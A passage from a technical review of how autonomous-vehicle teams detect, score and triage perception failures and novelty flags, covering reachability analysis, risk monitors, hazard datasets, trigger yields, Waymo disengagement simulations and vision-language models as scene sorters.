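The result also depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that scores of this kind are comparable only if they come from the same planner, and that engineers should verify the planner before using it to judge perception. Philion and colleagues' planner was fairly rough. The position it predicted as most likely was 1.27 metres from the true one on average.

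PKL requires the true objects in a scene, so a team can compute it only for scenes that are already labelled. It could help the team decide which known errors to fix first, but they can't use it to sort unlabelled flags.

### Finding the states that lead to failure

Another approach starts from the failure and works backwards. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, look for every starting state from which a camera-guided vehicle will end up somewhere it must not be. If O is the set of unsafe states and ζ_x(τ) is the vehicle's state at time τ after starting in state x, the set is

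V = { x : ζ_x(τ) ∈ O for some τ between t and T }

These states make up the backward reachable tube. Any image the camera records in one of them counts as unsafe, no matter how familiar it looks or how small the network's error on it is.

The main example is a simulated light aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. A run counts as a failure if the aircraft strays 10 metres or more from the centreline.

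Chakraborty and Bansal divided the possible positions and headings into a grid of about a million states. For each state, they rendered the camera image and recorded the steering command that the network's estimates produced. They then computed V from a function that gives the smallest distance to the unsafe set along the path from each state. If this distance is zero or less, the aircraft will leave the runway. The calculation took about 6.5 hours because it builds the answers for long paths from the answers for shorter ones. They estimated that simulating every path separately would take 67 days.

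Whether the aircraft stayed on the runway depended on its starting point and the time of day, not simply on how unusual the image was. From one starting point in the morning, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off. The aircraft stayed on the runway when Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to mislead the network. From another starting point, the network failed at night and succeeded in the morning, because it needed daylight to find the centreline.

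Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, used the same method to label 240,000 images as safe or unsafe, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier caught 90 to 97 per cent of the unsafe images at times of day and airports that were not in its training data.

The size of the network's error did not reliably predict failure. In some states the aircraft stayed on the runway despite a large error, and in others it left the runway despite a small one. Changing the threshold for a large error didn't solve the problem. Disagreement among five copies of the network was no better a predictor, because the copies sometimes gave the same wrong answer in states that led to failure and disagreed in states that didn't.

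This is good evidence that perception error and system failure do not always occur together, but an empty runway is much simpler than a street. The grid grows very quickly with the number of variables. One extra vehicle with a position, heading and speed adds four dimensions, which at 21 steps each multiplies the number of states by almost 200,000. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) replaces the exact tube with a neural approximation, but again tests it on a taxiing aircraft.

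One test runway had yellow lines that caused the steering network to make errors. The classifier often failed to flag images of this runway because no runway in its training data had yellow lines. A monitor that learns to recognise hazards can miss a new kind of hazard for the same reason that a perception model can miss a new kind of object.

### Estimating the risk during a drive

A moving car cannot check which objects are really there, and it has no time for a reachability calculation. Antonante and colleagues therefore start with evidence that perception may have failed, such as a disagreement between radar and camera. Their method generates plausible versions of the scene, for example with an obstacle where the radar detected one, and predicts how other road users will move in each. It then compares how risky the car's plan is in those versions with how risky it is in the scene the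 car perceives.

Let A be the risk in the perceived scene and B the risk in the plausible ones, measured for instance by how soon a collision would occur. With a limit θ on acceptable risk, the score is

R = Pr( B > θ | A ≤ θ )

This is the probability that the plan is too risky in the plausible scene, given that it appears acceptable in the perceived one. The threshold θ is set so that A stays below it with probability p.

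The two risks are usually correlated because most of the scene is the same. If a missed object has no effect on the plan, A and B are equal and R is zero. A method that treated the risks as independent would instead give R = 1 − p, or 10 per cent when p is 0.9. Antonante and colleagues use a statistical tool called a copula to model how the two risks vary together.

The method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was twice that of the best alternative on 100 realistic perception failures built from recorded driving. Some earlier methods raise the alarm too often because they assume other road users might behave in the worst possible way, such as trying to hit the car. Predicting likely behaviour avoids this, but if the predictions are wrong, as in Cruise's collision with the bus, the monitor's estimate of risk may be wrong too.

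Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a neural network to approximate these steps because running them separately was too slow. They made training examples by removing a vehicle or pedestrian from a recorded scene, planning a path without it, and scoring that path with the missing object put back. The network, SPARQ, can score a plan 42 times a second and suggest a safer one. It had a false-negative rate of 8.5 per cent and a false-positive rate of 8.1 per cent, which is still far too high for a car that brakes at every alarm.

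Both methods also need another component to detect the perception failure. *Safe Perception* (2022) notes that when such a component misses few objects, it tends to raise many false alarms. Estimating the risk to the plan can filter out alarms that don't matter, but it can't recover an object that every sensor missed.

### Uncertainty before crashes in novel scenes

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model's uncertainty warns of driving failures. In its benchmark, CARNOVEL, models learn from recordings of an automatic driver in one town in the CARLA simulator, then drive through scenes that the recordings lacked, such as roundabouts, hills and turns at unusual angles.

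The benchmark's detection score is the correlation between a model's uncertainty and its infractions, which include both accidents and violations of traffic rules. Filos and colleagues measured uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task. Each network k gives a probability q_k(y | x) that an expert driver would follow plan y in scene x, and the uncertainty is the variance of the logarithm across the networks:

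u(y) = Var_k [ log q_k(y | x) ]

In 50 crash scenes collected for each method, the variance across the ensemble four seconds before the crash was a useful warning sign. The likelihood from a single network was not, so a plan could have a normal likelihood under one network shortly before it led to a crash.

This seems to conflict with the runway study, in which disagreement among networks was a poor guide. The results may differ because Filos and colleagues measured disagreement about the whole plan, while Gupta and colleagues measured disagreement about the aircraft's position and heading. As in the first test of SelfOracle, none of the crashes happened in familiar conditions.

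The ensemble can also help the car choose a plan. One version, in the last column of the table, scores each plan by the lowest probability any network gives it, and picks the plan with the highest score. The table shows how often the car reached its destination without an infraction.

| Novel scene | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Turns at unusual angles | 74% | 87% |
| Hills | 70% | 88% |
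| Busy town | 47% | 63% |
| Roundabouts | 20% | 42% |

All four kinds of scene were new to the models, but the ensemble failed on about one in eight hills and more than half of the roundabouts. A flag that marked scenes only as "novel" would not distinguish the hills from the roundabouts. Novelty still mattered a great deal, because the single-network method had earlier succeeded almost every time in a second town with more familiar roads.

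### From unknown objects to hazards

Fishyscapes, a dataset for testing detectors, labels unknown objects in street scenes, and a detector does well if it picks out their pixels. *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz et al., 2025) cites the dataset as evidence that finding unexpected objects is far from solved even on ordinary city streets. But a label that means only "unknown" does not distinguish a strange sculpture on a lawn from one in the road.

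SegmentMeIfYouCan, a later benchmark, added a separate track for obstacles on the road, whether or not they belong to a known class. The track includes ordinary objects lying in the lane but excludes unusual objects off the road, such as a sculpture on a lawn. This is closer to what a car needs to detect, although an image still doesn't show whether the car was going to turn before reaching the obstacle.

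The COOOL challenges are video tasks about hazards outside the usual labels. The original dataset has more than 200 dashcam videos, with hazards such as kangaroos, wild boar, smoke and plastic bags blowing across the road. Contestants had to find the moment when the driver reacted, identify the hazard and describe it in words. The second challenge, in 2025, has about 700 videos, including footage from two other datasets. Its labels give the time left before the hazard or accident, whether the car with the camera is involved, and how severe any crash is. Objects in CODA, another driving dataset, were also selected for both risk and novelty.

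Time and severity are a clear improvement on a label for strangeness, but the COOOL videos come from dashcams and show how human drivers reacted. A driver may swerve for a plastic bag that the car could safely have driven over, or fail to react to something dangerous. The videos also can't show what a particular automated vehicle would have perceived or planned. A scene that COOOL labels as hazardous can therefore produce a benign flag if the vehicle detects a kangaroo and slows down in time.

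### Harmless errors and needless stops

A team that looked only at errors with dangerous consequences would miss useful warnings. Suppose a detector often fails to find people in dark raincoats, and one in 50 of the people it misses is standing in the car's path. On average, the detector would make 49 harmless misses before a dangerous one. They all expose the same weakness, which the team could have fixed after the first few.

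The importance of an error also depends on the vehicle's job. The false pedestrian detections in MEGVII's best scene didn't matter to a car waiting at a light, but Philion and colleagues point out that an automated taxi has to detect people on the pavement accurately. They therefore offer PKL as an addition to the usual scores, not a replacement.

Needless braking can also be a hazard, as in the ISO standard's road-sign example, and the danger depends on how hard the car brakes. Suppose the car from the earlier example is travelling at 50 km/h, with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed, and brakes at 7 m/s² for a harmless novelty, such as a mural that its software classifies as an obstacle. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then also brakes at 7 m/s², the second car hits the first at about 33 km/h. If the automated car slows at only 2 m/s² and the driver behind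 responds as before, the gap never falls below about 12 metres.

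## How many flagged scenes prove benign

A reviewer who opens a flagged scene will usually find that the vehicle dealt with it. How often this happens depends on the yield, which is the share of flags that match what the reviewers were looking for. A team looking for hazards may discard nearly all of a set of flags, even if a team collecting pictures of unusual objects would find many of them useful. A yield therefore means little without a statement of what the reviewers were counting.

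### Rare errors and Bayes' rule

Let E mean that a scene contains a perception error and F that the detector flags it. Bayes' rule gives the yield for errors:

P(E | F) = P(F | E) P(E) / P(F)

The numerator is the share of all scenes that contain an error and get a flag, and the denominator is the share of all scenes that get a flag. When errors are rare, most flagged scenes contain no error, even if the detector flags only a small percentage of error-free scenes, because there are so many of them.

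The example fleet described earlier recorded a million scenes, with errors in 3 per cent of the novel ones and 0.1 per cent of the familiar ones. Suppose its detector flags 90 per cent of the novel scenes and 2 per cent of the familiar ones.

| | Scenes | Flags | Errors flagged | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | 10,000 | 9,000 | 270 | 30 |
| **Familiar** | 990,000 | 19,800 | 20 | 970 |
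| **Total** | 1,000,000 | 28,800 | 290 | 1,000 |

P(F | E) is 22.5 per cent, P(E) is 0.129 per cent and P(F) is 2.88 per cent, so by Bayes' rule 1 per cent of flagged scenes contain errors. That is still about eight times the error rate in a random sample of scenes. But more than two thirds of the flagged scenes are familiar, and the detector misses about 1,000 of the 1,290 errors.

If one error in twenty leads to hazardous behaviour, the 28,800 flags include 14 or 15 hazardous scenes. Novel scenes then make up 31 per cent of the flags, scenes involving errors 1 per cent, and hazardous scenes 0.05 per cent.

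The example assumes that the detector responds only to whether a scene is novel or familiar, so within each row of the table it flags scenes with an error at the same rate as scenes without one. A score that also rises when the model's prediction is uncertain would do better, while a score like the Mahalanobis distance, which ranked ambiguous pictures as less novel than ordinary ones, could do worse.

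The example also assumes that errors in novel and familiar scenes are equally likely to be hazardous. If one in five of the errors in novel scenes were hazardous, about 55 of the flagged scenes would be hazardous, or one in 520. The example counts only hazards that begin with a perception error, so it leaves out cases like Waymo's school bus recall.

Better novelty detection would improve the yield for errors only to a limited extent. If the team improved the detector so that it flagged 0.2 per cent of familiar scenes instead of 2 per cent, this would remove 17,820 flags and lose only 18 errors. That improvement is well worth making, but it would raise the yield only to 2.5 per cent. A perfect novelty detector, which flagged every novel scene and nothing else, would reach 3 per cent, the error rate in novel scenes. To get beyond that, the team would need a score that responds to something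 other than novelty.

The rarity of hazards also limits the share of flagged scenes that are hazardous, whatever the score measures. The million scenes contain about 65 hazardous ones. If a detector caught all of them but still raised 28,800 flags, about one flag in 450 would be hazardous. For half of the flags to be hazardous, a detector that caught every hazardous scene could flag no more than about one in 15,500 of the others.

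Test results can hide how many flagged scenes are benign, because researchers usually put many anomalies in their tests. The language model that Elhafsi and colleagues used as a monitor caught 94 per cent of the stop signs on billboards, with a false-alarm rate of 22 per cent. If both rates held in a fleet where one scene in 10,000 contained such a billboard, only about one alarm in 2,300 would be for a billboard.

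### Unusual objects in the vehicle's way

The closest published count to a yield for novelty flags comes from the research dataset *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022). *CODA* collects unusual road objects from three existing driving datasets to test object detectors. The largest, ONCE, contains about a million scenes from Chinese cities, too many for people to look through, so an automatic filter screened them first.

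The filter first removes the ground from the lidar points, groups the remaining points into objects, and draws a box around each object in the camera image, leaving out small and distant ones. A segmentation network then discards boxes that mostly cover background, such as buildings and vegetation. Finally, an object detector trained on millions of similar scenes discards the objects it recognises as belonging to a common class. Any remaining box should contain something solid and fairly close that the detector did not recognise.

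After this, about 10 per cent of the scenes, or roughly 100,000, still had a box. People reviewed these and kept 1,057, about one in a hundred of those reviewed and one in a thousand of the whole dataset.

To be kept, a scene needed an object that met two criteria. The object had to be novel, meaning that it belonged to no common class or was an unusual example of one. It also had to be blocking, or about to block, a potential path of the vehicle. An odd object well off the road would fail the second criterion. An ordinary car that the detector missed because a van hid half of it would fail the first, even though missing it is a perception error.

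The 1 per cent is therefore not comparable with the 1 per cent in the fleet example, which counted errors. It also doesn't measure the share of flagged scenes that were hazardous, because nobody assessed how a vehicle drove in them. Most objects in CODA are things such as traffic cones and barriers, which a car may well drive around correctly.

The filter also differs from a typical novelty score because it detects solid objects near the vehicle. This excludes much of what makes an image look unusual, such as rain on the lens, a low sun or a mural. A score for the whole image would flag those scenes too, so a smaller share of its flagged scenes would probably contain novel objects in the vehicle's way.

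Nobody reviewed the 90 per cent of scenes that the filter discarded, but a separate test suggests that it missed many unusual objects. Li, Chen and colleagues ran it on scenes from KITTI in which they had already picked out the unusual objects by hand. Its boxes matched 64 per cent of the large objects and 40 per cent of the medium-sized ones, even when an overlap of 30 per cent counted as a match. If it did about as well on ONCE, the million scenes contained many more qualifying objects than the reviewers saw. Stricter thresholds would have left fewer scenes to review, but the filter would have missed more of these objects.

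The finished dataset, including the scenes from KITTI and nuScenes, has 1,500 scenes and 5,937 objects. Camera-based detectors did very badly on it, and the best reached an average recall of only 12.8 per cent. Average recall is the share of objects for which a detector drew a matching box, averaged over a range of overlap requirements from 50 per cent upwards. The table shows the best detector and two others, which were trained on different datasets.

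| Detector and training data | Its own test set | All CODA objects | CODA objects of common classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, BDD100K | 40.4% | 12.8% | 27.5% |
| Sparse R-CNN, Waymo | 49.8% | 10.1% | 29.5% |
| Deformable DETR, SODA10M | 49.4% | 7.2% | 34.6% |

More than 90 per cent of CODA's objects belong to classes outside the usual set, such as dogs and strollers, and the detectors had no label for most of these. In the second column of figures, any box around the object counted, whatever its label. But detectors learn to treat unlabelled objects as background, so the low figures reflect the choice of labels more than how well the detectors do their intended job.

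The last column is a fairer test, because it covers only pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. Recall was much lower there than on each detector's own test set, which fits the finding that models make more errors on rare examples of familiar classes. Part of the drop probably comes from changes of camera and country. The filter also contributed, because it removed objects that a good detector had recognised and left the harder ones. The strict overlap requirements lowered recall too. When only 50 per cent overlap was required, Deformable DETR found 60 per cent of the objects in the last column.

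All of these detectors used only the camera, so a car with lidar might have detected many of the objects they missed. The detectors are also from 2022 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### Hard braking and sudden swerves

Many recording systems save a scene because of how the vehicle moved. Researchers have long used these kinematic triggers in naturalistic driving studies, which record ordinary people's everyday trips with cameras and sensors fitted to their cars. SHRP 2, an American study, followed about 3,400 drivers between 2010 and 2013 and kept 5.5 million recordings. Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, report how often each trigger led reviewers to a real conflict.

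The table shows seven of the triggers. 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity, so braking at 0.65 g means slowing by about 6.4 m/s every second.

| Trigger | Condition | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | At least 0.65 g | 22% |
| Incident button | The driver pressed it | 15% |
| Freeway braking | At least 0.3 g on a freeway | 8% |
| Anti-lock brakes | The system activated | 4% |
| Yaw rate | A quick turn one way, then the other | 3% |
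| Sideways acceleration | At least 0.75 g for 0.2 seconds | 2% |
| Swerve | A full left-right cycle within 2 seconds | Under 1% |

A trigger was valid if the video showed a crash, a near-crash or a "crash-relevant conflict", in which somebody had to take evasive action that was not urgent. An incident-button trigger was also valid if the driver had only witnessed a conflict. The main benign category was the "non-conflict", an event within normal driving in which the driver's reaction was not evasive and nobody was at elevated risk. A firm stop at a traffic light could be a non-conflict.

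Even the 22 per cent for hard braking overstates how many of the triggers were serious. About half of the valid ones were the milder conflicts, so only about 11 per cent of all hard-braking triggers were crashes or near-crashes. Of the 1,549 crashes of all kinds in the database, 637 were low-risk tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb in a tight turn, and Hankey and colleagues thought only 271 were likely to have been reportable to the police. The reviewers also started with the strongest triggers, which probably raised the percentages.

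Hard braking is often a driver's response to danger, so a kinematic trigger measures a consequence of the hazard, which a novelty score does not. Even so, hard braking was benign almost four times out of five. This suggests that an even smaller share of the scenes flagged by a novelty score would be conflicts, but it doesn't prove it, because the SHRP 2 cars had human drivers, who brake for different reasons than an automated car does.

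Kinematic triggers also miss danger that nobody reacts to. Hankey and colleagues give the example of another vehicle that nearly drives into the side of the participant's car. If the participant did not brake or swerve, only the incident button would have marked the scene. A novelty score might also miss it, since cars at junctions are common.

Adding a second filter can improve a poor trigger, but the gain in yield may be small. *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms* (2015) describes a classifier that examines yaw-rate triggers before anyone watches the video. It removed 42 per cent of the invalid triggers and kept 92 per cent of the crashes and 81 per cent of the near-crashes. If 3 per cent of the triggers were valid beforehand, as in SHRP 2, and the classifier kept 85 per cent of these, the yield would rise only to about 4.3 per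 cent. Reviewers would have far fewer videos to watch, but more than 95 per cent would still show no conflict.

### Disengagements replayed in simulation

A test driver who takes over from an automated car also marks a scene for review. The recording shows only what the driver then did, so Waymo uses simulation to estimate what the car would have done.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) explains how to simulate what the car would have done without a disengagement, and reports results for 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019. The simulator takes the car's position and motion at the disengagement, along with the recorded sensor data. It then runs the software version the car used that day to work out where the car would have gone over the next few seconds. If this path never overlaps with the recorded positions of other road users, the simulation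 ends without contact.

An overlap does not prove there would have been a collision, because other people might have reacted to the car's different path. In one hypothetical case from the paper, the car starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The test driver sees that the pedestrian won't cross and takes over to maintain speed, so the driver behind has no reason to slow down. If the simulated car slows while the car behind keeps to its recorded path, they collide. Waymo therefore replaces the recorded path with a model of how a human driver would respond, including a reaction time and limits on braking and steering.

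More than 99.9 per cent of the disengagements led to no simulated contact. The remainder produced 29 simulated contacts, which implies more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles.

This yield is very low mainly because Waymo's paper counts any exit from automated driving as a disengagement, and only a tiny fraction of these exits happen for safety reasons. The share of contacts must be higher among disengagements where a driver took over because of danger.

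"No contact" is also a weaker condition than "benign". A simulated car that passed a cyclist with 10 centimetres to spare would count as "no contact", although most people would call the driving hazardous. Schwall and colleagues say that Waymo also looks for near misses, but the 99.9 per cent refers only to contact.

Some of the contacts, however, may not have involved hazardous behaviour by the Waymo car. The paper lists 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated, and nearly all involved a mistake or traffic violation by another road user. In two of the simulated contacts, a pedestrian or cyclist ran into the Waymo car.

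The simulations have limits too. For simplicity, the published results use a single response for each situation, but real reaction times vary, and a slightly slower driver might turn a near miss into a contact. The researchers also worked for Waymo and used its models of human behaviour.

Test drivers disengage the system on their own judgement or because the test requires it, so the yield from disengagements can't substitute for the yield from a novelty score. The method carries over better than the number, because when a test driver takes over in a scene that a detector has flagged as novel, the team can use the same kind of simulation to decide whether the flag was benign. When nobody takes over, the recording already shows what the car did.

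### Requests for remote assistance

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, but it can request advice from a person in a control centre. The robotaxi developer Motional says its cars do this in ambiguous or novel situations. These requests resemble live novelty flags more closely than disengagements do, because the car itself raises them.

Senator Edward Markey asked seven American operators how often their cars request remote help and how often the answer changes what the car does. Aurora (2026) and the other six described their remote assistance in letters to him in February and March 2026. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff help the cars. Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential. Without these numbers, nobody outside the companies can calculate what share of requests change what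 the car does.

The closest thing to a count of benign requests is Waymo's statement in its letter that its cars resolve a "vast majority" of their requests before an agent answers. The cars also request advice in ambiguous situations when they could confidently proceed without it. If this is accurate, most requests are benign in the sense that the car did not need help. But Waymo gives no percentage, and the cars may have resolved some of these requests incorrectly.

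Some requests have little to do with perceiving the road. For example, Waymo's agents also check whether a car is occupied or clean. A yield calculated over all requests would mix these checks with requests for a path around an obstacle.

Staffing figures don't narrow the number of requests much. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which drive over four million miles a week. If each request took an agent 30 seconds and the agents were busy half the time, they would answer about 700,000 requests a week, or one every six miles. If they were busy 5 per cent of the time, they would answer one every 57 miles.

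Motional reports that in 2022, about 90 per cent of its remote interactions were to help a car get past an unusual static obstacle. By March 2026, the share had fallen to about 6 per cent, which the company attributes to better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles.

If the number of other interactions had stayed the same, those for static obstacles would have fallen by more than 99 per cent. The real fall may have been smaller, because the other interactions could have become more common. The obstacles presumably did not become less strange, but the cars got better at driving around them and so requested help less often. A score based only on the obstacles' appearance might have flagged just as many as before.

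A car can also make a mistake after a remote agent answers its request. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation that found a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A company that counted every answered request as resolved would have counted this one as a success.

### The yield of operators' novelty flags

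None of these papers and letters gives the yield of a fleet operator's novelty flags, so they can't show whether a particular fleet's yield is closer to one in ten or one in 10,000. They do show that benign cases can greatly outnumber the rest, even when a flag is more directly linked to danger than novelty is.

Such a figure is useful only if the operator says what its reviewers were looking for, how it chose the threshold, and whether the reviewers opened all the flagged scenes or only the highest-scoring ones. The hard-braking triggers show that counting milder conflicts can double a yield without any change to the detector.

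The operator would also have to review a random sample of unflagged scenes, because a yield doesn't measure misses. In the fleet example, about one unflagged scene in 970 contains an error, so reviewers would find about ten errors in a sample of 10,000. Missed hazards are much harder to estimate this way because only about one unflagged scene in 19,000 is hazardous, and the same sample would probably contain none.

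## Sorting and labelling the flagged scenes

At two minutes per flag, reviewing the example fleet's 28,800 flags would take one person 960 hours, or 24 working weeks. The flags include 290 errors and 14 or 15 hazardous scenes, so the reviewer would spend more than three hours per error and about 66 hours per hazardous scene. Using software to remove most of the flags first would save much of this time, but the software will also discard some scenes that matter, and nobody will notice unless someone checks the discarded scenes.

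### From trigger to decision

The order below is one workable sequence, not any company's documented procedure.

#### Trigger and upload

When the novelty score passes the threshold, the car saves a clip of the seconds before and after that moment. Most other recordings never leave the car. This filtering step makes by far the largest cut, removing 971,200 of the million scenes in the example fleet, along with 1,000 of the 1,290 errors.

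A clip that is too short can also omit the cause of an event or its outcome. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a dataset built from Motional's driving logs, keeps ten seconds on either side of the moment when the car had to make a decision.

#### Near-duplicates

A car stuck for a minute behind a van with a mural can raise 600 flags at ten frames a second, and other cars in the fleet may pass the same van all week. Software can group flags that are close in time, place and appearance, and keep one from each group.

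Greer and Trivedi note that limiting the number of recordings from one location may help with mapping signs and lanes, but not with estimating traffic flow, where the traffic matters more than the place. Removing similar frames can also discard hazards. If 599 frames show only the van and one shows a child's leg beside its rear wheel, a score for the whole image may well treat all 600 as duplicates. Keeping the frame with the hardest braking or the closest approach is safer than keeping the first one. The team should also record the size of each group, because 40 cars braking for the same mural would point to a fault.

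#### A rerun with a larger model

A larger model then processes the clip again offline. It has no deadline and can use later frames, so a shape that was ambiguous at 80 metres may be clear by the time the car is 20 metres away. If the larger model finds the same objects as the car did, the software closes the flag.

This removes scenes that looked odd but that the car perceived correctly. It also removes scenes where both models make the same error, which is likely if they learned from the same labels. If annotators skipped distant pedestrians, for example, both models would have learned to ignore them. Comparing objects can't reveal a wrong prediction, such as the one that led to Cruise's collision with the bus.

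#### Relevance to the vehicle's path

Where the two models disagree, the software checks whether the difference could have changed how the car drove. It can use a planner-based measure such as PKL, treating the objects detected by the larger model as the true ones. This filters out disagreements such as a missed car at the far end of a car park.

Discarding errors that seem harmless may wrongly remove a case where a missed person on the pavement was about to step out. It also removes harmless errors that share a cause with dangerous ones, like the missed people in dark raincoats. Counting the discarded errors by type would let the team notice such a pattern.

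#### Human review

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo's labellers examine clips for a public dataset of rare scenes. They watch the whole clip, find the earliest frame in which the critical event is visible, and write down why they chose that frame.

Reviewers can recognise harmless scenes that the software could not rule out, but they make mistakes. A reviewer who has just closed 200 benign clips may close the next one too quickly. Camera footage alone doesn't show what the car failed to detect, so reviewers need to see the car's detections and planned path drawn over the image.

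#### Decision

The reviewer can then make one or more of four decisions.

| Decision | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Close | The car handled the scene, and the team already has enough scenes like it |
| Label | Perception made an error, or the training data contain few similar examples |
| Add to a test set | A later software release should be able to handle the same scene |
| Open a safety analysis | The car behaved hazardously, or would have done so if nobody had taken over |

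A scene should not go into both the training data and the test set. Near-duplicates should also be kept together in one set or the other, since a model trained on one frame of the mural will do well on the next frame.

#### How the losses add up

If removing duplicates, rerunning the larger model and checking the path each keep 90 per cent of the flagged errors, and together cut the flags to a tenth, review takes 96 hours instead of 960. The reviewers see 211 of the 290 flagged errors, about one every 27 minutes, but these are only 16 per cent of all the errors in the fleet's recordings.

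In a real case published by Waymo, Xu and colleagues started with 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. They applied rules, such as one for vehicles cutting in, to automatic labels of objects and their movements, and used Google's Gemini to search for particular rare objects. This left 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers kept 30 per cent of that, about 0.03 per cent of the original.

The 30 per cent is a yield for rare, challenging driving, not for errors or hazards. The 0.03 per cent is the share that Xu and colleagues' process found, though they treat it as the frequency of such driving. The true frequency is higher if the rules missed many rare scenes.

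### Vision-language models as sorters

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. It could do part of the reviewer's work by judging whether a flagged scene was dangerous. Results published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that this can save time, but that it is not yet safe to let the model close flags unchecked.

Huang and colleagues had the highest yield. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to search Motional's logs, which engineers had already filtered. They gave it 30-second clips from the front camera, at one frame a second, and told it to score each from 1 to 10, mainly by the effect on the car's behaviour. A clip of an unusual object was to score at most 4 if the object made no difference to the drive, and at least 5 if the car braked or yielded for it. Human experts checked the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72 per cent as valid rare scenarios.

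This criterion is much closer than novelty to what a safety team needs, but it can miss hazards. A car that should have reacted and didn't shows no change in behaviour, so the model may give the clip a low score. This could happen with a car that drove past a school bus's stop arm without slowing down. The front camera would also have missed the bus that came up behind Google's Lexus. The 81.72 per cent figure doesn't account for these missed hazards, because it covers only clips that scored 5 or more.

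*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 500 images of roads in Bangladesh. The models correctly judged whether a hazard was present in 88.0 to 89.2 per cent of images, but 89 per cent of the images contained one, so answering "yes" every time would have done as well. The model with the most accurate severity ratings got 61.2 per cent right but recognised none of the 58 high-severity scenes. The model that recognised the most high-severity scenes found 13.

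The models did even worse at judging whether a risk was immediate or latent. A latent risk is one that might develop later, as when a bus hides part of the road. None of the models got more than 12.4 per cent right, although answering "latent" every time would have scored 81 per cent. Some of the errors may be reasonable disagreement with the labels, because timing is hard to judge from a single image and only one student labelled each image before the team reviewed it. Larger models might also do better. Still, a team that used one of these three models to pick out the most serious flags would miss most of them.

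Hazard labels also depend on how a team asks for them. *Vision-Language Truck Driving Advisories Grounded in Provincial Rules and Forecast Risks* (2026) compares two ways of labelling hazards in truck recordings. In one, a model answers a multiple-choice questionnaire. In the other, the same model describes the scene freely and a language model turns the description into labels.

| | Questionnaire | Free description |
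|---|---|---|
| Average recall | 63.1% | 53.6% |
| False-alarm rate | 10.2% | 14.1% |
| Recall, roadside activity | 53.8% | 7.7% |
| Recall, closing gap to the vehicle ahead | 55.6% | 0% |

When a model describes a scene freely, it tends to leave out hazards it was not asked about. In the second COOOL challenge, AlShami and colleagues also have entrants answer narrower questions before a model writes the incident report.

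If one in a hundred of the 28,800 flags showed a particular hazard, a questionnaire with these average rates would pass about 3,090 flags to reviewers, cutting review time from 960 hours to 103. The reviewers would find 182 of the 288 real cases, so about 6 per cent of the flags they watched would show the hazard. The other 106 cases would be closed without anyone watching them.

Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, tried a method that needs less computation and could run in the car. It uses CLIP to measure how well each frame fits a phrase such as "hazard on the road" and subtracts the score for a phrase such as "normal driving scene". If the difference passes a threshold, the method raises an alert. It did so in every hazard video from COOOL and raised no false alert in 70 per cent of normal clips. However, they tuned the thresholds on the labelled hazard videos,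 so recall would probably be lower on new ones. With false alerts in 30 per cent of normal clips, more than 8,000 of the 28,800 flags would still need review.

### Reviewers' time and missed cases

Lowering the threshold finds more errors, but each additional one usually takes longer to find. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) ranks traffic events by estimated risk. According to the dataset's labels, 95 per cent of the top 100 events were dangerous, as were 79.9 per cent of the top 1,000. About 78 per cent of the events ranked from 101 to 1,000 were therefore dangerous. The 78 per cent figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to extend a list from 100 events to 1,000, because it measures the yield from reviewing the extra 900.

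In the example fleet, the yield falls much faster. Flagging 2 per cent of familiar scenes instead of 0.2 per cent adds 594 hours of review but finds only 18 more errors, which is 33 hours of review per extra error. The other 272 errors take about 1.3 hours each to find.

A team can set the threshold by deciding how much time an error is worth. If a review takes c minutes and finding an error is worth V minutes, it should keep reviewing as long as

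P(error | score) ≥ c / V

If a review takes two minutes and finding an error is worth four hours, reviewing is worthwhile as long as at least one flag in 120 reveals an error. The team should apply this limit to the flags just above the threshold, because they yield fewer errors than the average flag. Finding a hazard is worth much more than finding a harmless error, so a team looking for hazards should accept a lower yield.

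The error probability near the threshold is hard to know in advance. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested ways to choose thresholds for live monitors, using small collections of everyday pictures and house numbers. Thresholds worked best when they were set using examples of the problem the monitor would later face, such as blurred images or a particular set of new classes. When that problem was not known in advance, using ordinary images alone worked better than using a mixture of other problems.

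Common formulas for a good threshold can also give bad advice about review. Dang and colleagues first maximised F1, and in 116 of 864 tests the resulting threshold rejected every image. They then tried the g-mean:

g = √(recall × specificity)

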